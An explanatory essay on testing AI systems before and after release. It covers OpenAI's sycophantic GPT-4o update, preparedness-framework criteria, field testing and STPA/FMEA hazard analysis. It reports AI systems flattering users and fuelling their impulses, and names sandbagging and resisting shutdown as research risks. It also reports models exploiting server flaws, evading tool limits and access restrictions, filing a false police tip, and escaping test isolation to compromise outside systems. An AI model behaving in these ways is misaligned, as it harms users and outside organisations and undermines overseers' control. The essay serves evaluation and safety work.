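Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to please users rather than give honest or useful answers. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

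The problem came partly from how OpenAI trained the update. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's answers using several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

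OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, which use fixed datasets to test mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| An A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model | Users seemed to like it |
| Spot checks by expert testers, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks" | Some testers felt that the model was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |
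| Safety evaluations | No test for sycophancy |

The tests that could block a release at OpenAI mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide. It had begun to measure hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the expert testers did not explicitly flag it.

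OpenAI therefore relied on the good numbers despite a vague unease. By Sunday 27 April, usage and feedback had made the problem clear. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was giving automated evaluations and A/B tests more weight than the vibe checks. OpenAI also calls the release "the wrong call". Both are right in hindsight, but it is hard to turn this into a rule because OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If they felt uneasy about half of all updates, their unease would be a poor reason to cancel a release, but still a good reason to spend a few more days finding out what was bothering them.

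The A/B test had a clearer weakness, because OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to train the model and to judge the trial. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on a test that counted approval. Suppose a fraudster has told one of the bank's customers to ignore any warnings, and she asks the chatbot whether the bank is being overcautious. A sycophantic chatbot would agree with her, and she might give it a thumbs-up before she loses her savings.

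OpenAI announced several changes to its release process:

- It would add sycophancy tests.
- Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could block a release, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good.
- Some updates would first go to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
- Spot checks would carry more weight in the final decision.
- Release notes would describe known limitations, including those of small updates.

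OpenAI also acknowledged that people had begun to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus of its safety work. In October 2025, it announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that it was adding emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models. The way people used ChatGPT had led to tests that a list of dangerous capabilities would not have suggested.

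### Must a tracked risk be measurable?

OpenAI updated its *Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025, nine days before it began releasing the sycophantic model. The framework applies to small updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability, so it would not have covered this one. OpenAI fully tracks a risk under the framework if the risk meets five criteria.

| Criterion | Meaning |
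|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can describe how an advanced model would lead to the harm |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for harm |
| Severe | The harm reaches the level of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Net new | People could not cause the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | The harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly stop it once it had begun |

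Risks that don't meet all five criteria can become research categories. OpenAI commits to studying how these risks could cause harm and to developing better tests for them. These categories include "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in a test than in real use, and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's framework covers only "specific named and measurable things that might go wrong". Requiring risks to be measurable can perpetuate gaps in testing. A risk with no good test has no threshold to trigger safeguards, so a company under pressure may see little reason to pay for a test. Risks that researchers already know how to test would then keep getting most of the attention.

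The strength of this objection depends on the rule's wording. If the rule covers risks that OpenAI "can construct" a test for, a risk would qualify before the test existed. But *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes tracked categories as areas where the company has "mature evaluations", which favours risks that already have tests much more strongly.

OpenAI moved nuclear risk from its tracked list to its research list, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information. The company also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material. It still expects to build safeguards against requests for help with such weapons.

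The first version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion, but the 2025 version makes it neither a tracked nor a research category. Mowshowitz considers this a serious mistake and finds OpenAI's reasons unconvincing. OpenAI argues that persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It continues to study persuasion and investigate misuse outside the framework. The decision is therefore weak evidence that measurability alone excludes important risks, but it shows how much can depend on a company's own criteria.

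The best reason to require measurable thresholds is that crossing one has expensive consequences, so a company needs to know when it has happened. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that new tests of its unreleased model Astra meant it could no longer rule out the "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and started monitoring every use of the model as an agent. The monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Managers would find it much harder to justify that expense, or to resist pressure to end the monitoring, if nobody could specify what the model had to do to trigger it.

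OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that further tests had convinced the company by 1 September that Astra met the threshold. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, but the company was still applying it to Astra in September.

It makes sense to require measurability for a threshold that triggers action automatically, but a risk that is hard to measure still belongs on the list, where it can remind a team to look for other kinds of evidence. OpenAI took a similar position after the sycophancy episode, when it committed to blocking releases based on qualitative signals even if it couldn't perfectly quantify the problem. The bank could set a numerical limit for wrong blocks and give a named manager the power to delay a chatbot release if experienced staff think the chatbot agrees too readily.

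For harmful manipulation, OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring after release. This makes sense for influence operations, because a test of one conversation can't reveal that hundreds of accounts are spreading the same story. But monitoring works only once people are using the model, and someone has to decide in advance how much suspicious activity would lead the company to restrict the product.

### Field testing

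Field testing with ordinary users can reveal some problems before a full release. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes NIST's ARIA pilot, which involved five organisations and seven applications. Each field tester had a goal, such as planning a trip or a meal that suited their own dietary restrictions. They followed no script and could ask as many questions as they liked.

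Afterwards, participants answered a questionnaire on whether the application had given them information that conflicted with their dietary needs, and how likely they were to cook the meal. The second question is a step towards measuring what people do with an answer, although someone who intends to cook a meal may not do so. NIST describes the test conditions as "pseudo-real".

Field testers and trained annotators sometimes judged the same application differently. NIST gives these example scores out of 10, where higher means more risk.

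| Application | Field testers | Annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 1.67 | 3.06 |
| Television guide | 5.00 | 3.58 |
| Meal planner | 2.03 | 3.56 |

The testers and annotators answered different questions, so the gaps between their answers are only suggestive. But a team that used only one of these groups could miss problems the other would notice. A tester might be satisfied with a recipe because she hasn't noticed an unsuitable ingredient, and an annotator might not realise how annoying it is to have a plot spoiled. In 111 of 741 early ratings, the annotators couldn't tell whether an application had broken its rules.

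According to NIST, a large number of such interactions can show how often, and for whom, a product has good or bad effects. The bank could ask 200 customers to use its chatbot after a simulated block and see how many manage to contest the block. It would need to include people who are short of time or uneasy with technology, because volunteers for a chatbot trial are probably more comfortable with chatbots than most customers.

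The UK's Financial Conduct Authority supports tests under more realistic conditions through its AI Live Testing scheme, which began in 2025. Financial firms in the scheme work with the regulator as they try out AI systems in real markets. A bank in such a scheme could see whether blocked customers got their money back, which a simulated block can't show. But any mistakes would affect real customers.

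### From complaints and incidents to better tests

After release, the bank should collect at least complaints, appeals against blocks, incident reports, and random samples of ordinary use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists similar sources of evidence, including automated monitoring, support tickets, staff concerns, regulators and the press. OpenAI assesses how severe a possible incident is, investigates its root cause and scope, and then works on longer-term solutions.

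Each source misses some problems. People who don't know that the chatbot misled them won't complain, and those who enjoy its flattery may rate it highly. Suppose reviewers read a random sample of 300 conversations about fraud warnings and find six (2%) in which the chatbot agreed with a customer who wanted to ignore the warning. Perhaps only one of those six customers complained. If the bank has 10,000 conversations about fraud warnings a month, the chatbot probably does this about 200 times a month, with a plausible range from 90 to 430.

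The team then needs to ask why its tests didn't prevent the problem, because fixing only the product would leave the same gap in testing for the next version.

| Finding after release | What went wrong with the tests | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot agrees that a fraud warning is silly | The bank had no test for this | Add staged conversations with coached "customers" |
| The model blocks many transfers abroad | The test data contained few such transfers | Add recent transfers abroad and report their results separately |
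| Staff release a rent payment within two hours, but after the landlord's noon deadline | The two-hour criterion was too loose for urgent payments | Set a shorter limit for payments due that day |
| Customers can't find the instructions for contesting a block, as call-centre staff had warned | Managers ignored a valid result | Let a named person delay the release |
| Every version of the chatbot passes the same 300 simple prompts | The test no longer separates good versions from bad ones | Retire most of the prompts and write harder ones |

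In the fourth row, as in the sycophancy episode, the team had relevant evidence, so another test might achieve little. Changing how managers weigh the evidence would help more.

A new test should cover more than the exact case that went wrong. If the bank adds only the conversation from one complaint, engineers can teach the chatbot to handle that conversation and nothing else. The team should write many variations of the conversation, with different stories and customers, and withhold some from the engineers. It should also run the new test on the old version of the chatbot. If the old version passes, the test can't detect the problem that prompted it.

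Retiring a test carries some risk, because the fault might return. The bank could keep 20 of its 300 simple prompts as a quick check after each update. It should also record why it dropped the rest, so that a later team can reconsider if the product changes. Similarly, when OpenAI accepts a risk, it documents foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold. For the bank, these might include a new kind of scam or launching the chatbot in another language.

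### Harm caused by tests

Tests can harm people who don't know a test is happening. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by its model Claude. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on one of its tools. Some cases involved US government websites.

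Anthropic judged the real-world impact of these cases to be minimal, but the affected organisations may disagree. In one case, Claude submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

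Tests of hacking ability have had more serious effects. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how models in the company's own tests got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

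These tests ran without some of the usual safeguards because the testers wanted to know what the models could do at full strength. This makes isolation especially important, and testers can't assume it works. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which an outside partner's test environment was supposed to have no internet connection but had one by mistake. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some relevant transcripts, which turned out to include the fourth incident, so Anthropic widened it to about 481 million. The wider search found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

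AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests, and Anthropic has suspended live access in all its internal evaluations. Both changes protect outsiders but make the tests less realistic. Testers can also reduce the danger by using a harmless substitute. NIST's testers tried to make a chatbot reveal television plots, as a stand-in for private or dangerous information, so a failure would reveal only how a series ended. However, a model might be less likely to reveal dangerous information than a plot.

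The bank faces the same choice on a smaller scale. Suppose it tries Model B on a random 5% of payments for a month and keeps Model A for the rest. Compared with using Model A throughout, it would expect to stop 20 more frauds and wrongly block 200 more genuine payments. If a missed fraud does £400 of harm and a wrong block does £20, the trial would prevent £8,000 of harm and cause £4,000. But most of the customers whose payments it wrongly blocks would not be those it protects from fraud, and no customer has agreed to take part.

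The bank could first run Model B without letting it block any payments, and record which ones it would have blocked. This would show roughly how many payments the model would wrongly block, but not how customers would cope. To find that out, the bank could then run a small live trial, with staff ready to release payments quickly and compensation for anyone who loses money. The trial would end early if the number of wrong blocks reached a set limit.

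## Whether risk assessment changes what is tested

The hypothetical bank's STPA analysis led it to test release times and how easily customers can contest a block, which accuracy, precision, recall and F1 don't measure. But an invented example can't show that a method works better than the alternatives, and a real team might have thought of the same tests after an afternoon with the call-centre staff. To justify the extra work, STPA or FMEA should lead teams to tests they would otherwise have missed, and those tests should reduce harm. There is limited but encouraging evidence that these methods lead to new tests, and almost no evidence that the new tests reduce harm.

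### First impressions from 30 practitioners

For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies between June and August 2022. All of them worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning: 11 as researchers, nine as analysts or advisers, eight as managers and two as engineers. Most worked for large multinational technology firms. The team recruited participants through its own contacts and recommendations.

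These practitioners usually began by listing possible harms, using published research and brainstorming. Engineers first tested accuracy, precision and recall. They added tests for social risk, which one engineer described as "bespoke for every project". For these, engineers might compare results between groups or try to provoke bad outputs. After a launch, the practitioners had no rigorous way to find harms unless users, journalists or outside auditors reported them.

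The interviewer then spent about five minutes explaining each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. About ten minutes of discussion followed each explanation. None of the participants was an expert in safety engineering.

| Method | What participants valued | What they doubted |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Ordered steps that could guide their existing brainstorming | It pays little attention to how people use a system; a large model has no clear parts to list |
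| STPA | It starts with the people affected and what they could lose; it covers links between systems | Control and feedback are a crude description of social life; the ideas are unfamiliar and take longer to learn |

Participants also questioned how either method would work for a system with no fixed use, such as a large language model. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies might need to hire a new type of person. Participants were interested in exploring STPA only if they had concrete evidence of its benefits.

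These interviews couldn't provide that evidence because they recorded only first impressions. Nobody completed an analysis or wrote a test. Participants also ran out of time before they could say much about STPA's last step, the causal scenarios, which is where the bank's team got most of its ideas for tests. Rismani and colleagues cite a less favourable earlier study, in which Martelaro and colleagues interviewed eight practitioners and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

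### Both methods on one image generator

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied both FMEA and STPA to text-to-image models. They drew on workshops with 15 artists, interviews with eight people who developed or evaluated such models, and published documents. They analysed three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with filters for prompts and images, and a filmmaker's use of the finished product to plan a video. They used FMEA to list failure modes, or ways a step could go wrong, and STPA to list unsafe control actions.

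| Stage | FMEA failure modes | STPA unsafe control actions | Example from FMEA | Example from STPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing data | 22 | 22 | A filter meant to remove other languages also removes new English words | The responsible AI team sends its filtering requirements too late |
| Adding filters | 14 | 16 | The prompt filter misses Arabic written in Latin letters | New filters aren't ready in time for launch |
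| Making a video | 11 | 9 | The filmmaker chooses an image that could harm some viewers | The client sends the requirements late |

Each method produced 47 items in total, but this doesn't mean the methods are equally thorough. The lists were illustrative, and the STPA analysis of the training data covered only four of the six control actions in its diagram.

The content of the lists is more informative. Both methods showed that a language filter could remove new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, so the finished product might serve artists from those groups poorly. The researchers had not seen this problem discussed publicly for image generators. A tester could act on this finding directly by giving the filter a sample of recent slang and counting how much it removes.

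FMEA missed some coordination failures that STPA found, such as the late filtering requirements. An engineer testing the filter alone would not discover that nobody had told the product team what to filter. It is harder to tell what STPA missed, because Rismani and colleagues don't match the two methods' findings item by item. They credit FMEA with examining each step in detail and consider it especially comprehensive for analysing processes.

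The case study has three weaknesses as evidence about testing. One person led both analyses, so ideas from one could have influenced the other. The study did not compare the analyses with usual practice, and the eight developers and 15 artists might have produced a similar list if someone had just asked them what could go wrong. The analyses produced lists of failures, scores and safety requirements, but no list of tests that a team went on to run.

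### From hazards to actual tests

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon used their studies of the sepsis warning, the insulin pump and the image generator to develop a guide to using STPA on machine learning, called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE). They argue that PHASE helps analysts find hazards across a whole system, include social harms in the analysis, trace each harm to someone who can reduce it, and watch for new hazards as the system changes.

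PHASE adds a type of causal scenario that traditional STPA usually leaves out, in which a system's abilities or uses change faster than its safeguards. For example, the bank might extend its fraud model from personal to business accounts while staff still follow release rules written for personal payments. A blocked payroll could leave 50 employees without wages. This risk is a reason to repeat the release-time test on business accounts before extending the model, even if the model's accuracy has stayed the same.

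The sepsis case shows how this approach could lead to different tests. An audit of the warning model alone might find acceptable accuracy and fairness, but a doctor could still misunderstand an alert and misdiagnose a baby. A team that saw this risk could test how doctors interpret alerts. The paper doesn't report that anyone did so, or that fewer babies came to harm. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon checked the hazards they identified against published research and with experts, and piloted the guide with graduate students to improve it, but they didn't compare it with another method.

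More direct evidence comes from a data scientist at a company with more than 500 employees, one of the 19 practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed in 2025. The data scientist uses STPA to identify hazards, turns the resulting constraints into product requirements, and builds a matrix that links every test to a set of requirements. When a test fails, the team knows which requirement the product has not met and can intervene at once. Without a systematic approach, the interviewee said, evaluators end up telling colleagues that a finished product is bad and has to be rebuilt.

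At the bank, such a matrix would link the test of release times to the requirement to release genuine payments within two hours. If the test failed, the team would know which requirement was at risk, but it would still have to find out whether the cause was the queue, a shortage of staff or a software fault.

The interviewee's account shows that STPA can produce a working list of tests in a company. It doesn't show how that list differed from the one the team would otherwise have written, and one practitioner out of 19 is not evidence of wide use. Qi and colleagues found that published analyses also rarely get as far as tests.

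### Google's experience with outages

Google has probably published more about using STPA on ordinary software than any other company. *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, a USENIX article by Google engineers, reports that they found hundreds of scenarios that could have led to problems, and that each analysis took weeks of work. They use the resulting safety requirements to develop test plans, among other things.

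The main example is a 2021 outage at Google. The company's software reduced a service's computing quota if the service consistently used less than its allowance. The software received a figure for one critical service that was far too low, so it planned a cut that would leave the service short of resources. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could stop a mistaken cut, but nobody received a warning, and the cut caused a significant outage.

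Engineers had paid much more attention to how the software calculated quotas than to the information it received. The software would have passed a test of the calculation alone, because it responded to the false figure as its designers intended. STPA directs attention to this kind of fault by having analysts identify the information each part of a system needs. The bank would have a similar fault if its fraud model worked as designed but a customer's confirmation had not reached it because the message was still in a queue.

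Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, cites an earlier Google pilot in which two engineers working part-time for five months identified defects. According to Google, discovering these defects early "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". Mylius also finds that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. In the talk *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, Google engineer Klein (2025) makes the stronger claim that using STPA during design has prevented major incidents.

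These accounts are good evidence that experienced engineers find STPA useful, but weaker evidence of how many incidents it prevents. An engineer who already knows about an outage can easily see how an earlier analysis would have revealed its cause, and nobody can observe the outages that didn't happen. The accounts also come from people who promote the method. They concern reliable service, and a system could run without interruption while wrongly blocking thousands of customers' payments.

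Other methods besides STPA also lack controlled comparisons. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) argue that most approaches to evaluating AI systems lack evidence that they are usable and effective. They tried their own approach, which combines interviews with a rubric of good practice, on a tool for tagging business documents and another for allocating housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. The results were encouraging, but the researchers didn't try to establish that a better development process causes better outcomes. They say this would require long-term studies across several fields.

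### The cost of analysis and training

The image-generator study took 10 to 12 hours for each method at each stage, or 60 to 72 hours in all, plus the time for workshops and interviews. A full analysis by a company would usually take longer. Teams that need the time for other tests may reasonably ask what they would gain from the analysis.

A team can begin with its worst potential losses, as Mylius suggests, and stop if the analysis isn't revealing anything useful. Google is adapting STPA to make it more practical for commercial software, according to its podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*.

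The cost may also be small compared with the harm. Suppose two of the bank's staff spend six weeks on an analysis, at a cost of £24,000. It leads the bank to test release times and then speed up releases, which cuts the average harm from each of Model B's 5,000 monthly wrong blocks from £20 to £16. Customers would be £20,000 a month better off, so the benefit would exceed the cost of the analysis in the second month, not counting the cost of the faster releases. But the bank would pay for the analysis while its customers received most of the benefit, so the analysis could still look like a poor investment to the bank.

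Trained staff are scarcer than time. Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* describes how the company began training its own engineers in STPA in 2021, with a class of 40. Examples from other industries, such as the crash of a Mars lander, didn't persuade software engineers that the method applied to them, so the trainers switched to examples from Google. The first three-day workshop filled within days, but only about half of those registered attended. Most of those who attended enjoyed it but never tried STPA on their own systems.

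Google responded with 30- and 60-minute tutorials, and began recording a course in which engineers analyse their own system as they learn. Holthaus still expects an expert to join each analysis later. The bank could hire an experienced facilitator for its first analysis instead of sending everyone on a course. It would still need its own call-centre staff and customers to take part, because a facilitator wouldn't know that confirmations wait in a queue.

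### Scores that look more exact than they are

Some of the practitioners interviewed in 2022 worried about putting numbers on social risks. One said that a concern might be serious even though "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely". FMEA requires a score even in such cases, and in the image-generator study Rismani and colleagues used scales from the car industry, which were not designed for harms such as a filter removing a group's slang.

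Multiplying the scores magnifies any mistakes in them. At the bank, the late-rent failure's total of 210 came from scores of 7, 5 and 6, and the stolen savings' total of 60 came from scores of 10, 2 and 3. If every score could be wrong by one point, the first total could be as low as 120 (6 × 4 × 5) and the second as high as 120 (10 × 3 × 4), so the two failures could be tied.

This is a good reason not to choose tests by the totals, but the team can still use FMEA to list failures and discuss why people scored them differently. It can then estimate the harms in pounds or numbers of customers wherever it has data. STPA avoids the problem because it doesn't use scores.

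### Assessors who can't delay a launch

The most serious objection is that a risk assessment may produce a document without changing the product. The 2022 interviewees said that ethicists and social scientists often worked outside product teams and had to persuade engineers to act on their findings. Product teams earned credit for launches, and some saw risk assessment as a delay. Four of the six companies had formal ethics reviews, but participants said that a company could make such reviews voluntary. One participant said that the team assessing part of a system might not "have decision-making power". Some recommended changes could take months or years, and the product team's priorities largely determined which ones were made.

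STPA can partly address this problem by including the launch decision in the analysis. The bank's team could list "managers launch the chatbot before anyone has tested whether customers can contest a block" as an unsafe control action, and then require a named person to approve the test results before launch. In the image-generator case, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon identified a similar scenario, in which a responsible AI analyst doesn't have time to review the data before the product has to launch.

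A written requirement doesn't give anyone the power to enforce it, though. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon accept that STPA needs a company that values safety and will pay for it. The written record may even discourage people from looking for problems. A programme manager interviewed in 2022 described teams that set their own standards of fairness and then wondered, "If I'm wrong, am I liable?"

Safety engineering has accompanied large reductions in accidents in aerospace and medical devices. But Rismani and colleagues also note that its successful adoption in medical devices and cars came with changes to regulation and to the companies themselves. Those industries' records therefore don't show what the same methods would achieve in a software company where nobody has to act on the findings.

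### A study that would settle the matter

A randomised trial could separate the effect of a method from the effect of having careful staff. Researchers would recruit teams about to build or revise consumer products and ask each for its current list of tests. They would then randomly assign some teams to use STPA or FMEA and the rest to continue their usual practice.

The usual-practice teams should get the same amount of time and an equally skilled facilitator. Otherwise, the teams doing risk assessment might think of more tests only because they had extra time and a facilitator.

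When the teams had finished, assessors who didn't know which method each had used would compare the new lists of tests with the old ones. A team could lengthen its list by adding ten versions of an accuracy test, so the assessors should count only the new tests that address a plausible cause of harm to customers. They should also record which of those tests each team ran and what the team changed as a result.

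This part of the trial needn't be very large. Suppose usual-practice teams add an average of two useful tests and STPA teams add four, with a standard deviation of two in each group. About 17 teams in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Measuring harm would require a much larger study. If 20% of products normally had a serious incident within a year and STPA halved that to 10%, the researchers would need about 200 teams in each group for the same chance of detecting the effect. They would need fewer teams if they studied a more common outcome, such as how long wrongly blocked customers wait for their money.

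The researchers would also have to look for harm the same way in both groups. A bank that starts asking blocked customers about late rent will record more late rent than a bank that never asks, even if its customers are better off. Counting the incidents that firms report could therefore make an effective method appear harmful. Interviewers from outside the firms would measure harm more fairly by questioning a random sample of every product's customers.

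The researchers could also test whether authority matters as much as the method by randomly choosing half the teams in each group and giving a named person on each of those teams the power to delay the launch. If STPA produced better lists whether or not anyone had that power, but reduced harm only where someone did, companies would know that training analysts wasn't enough. Detecting that pattern reliably would take even more teams.

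A quicker study could use products that have already had incidents. Researchers would give new teams only the information available before launch, ask half of them to use STPA, and see which teams proposed a test that would have revealed the problem. The teams must not recognise the product, or they would have the benefit of hindsight. This study would show whether STPA helps people think of the right test, but not whether a company would run it.

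The bank can keep a dated copy of its test list from before the STPA analysis and, a year later, check which of the added tests it ran, which found a problem and which problems it fixed. Because it can't run a trial of hundreds of teams, it would have no comparison group and wouldn't know whether a simple meeting with call-centre staff would have done as well. But if none of the added tests led to a change, the bank would have good reason to question either the analysis or the managers who received it.
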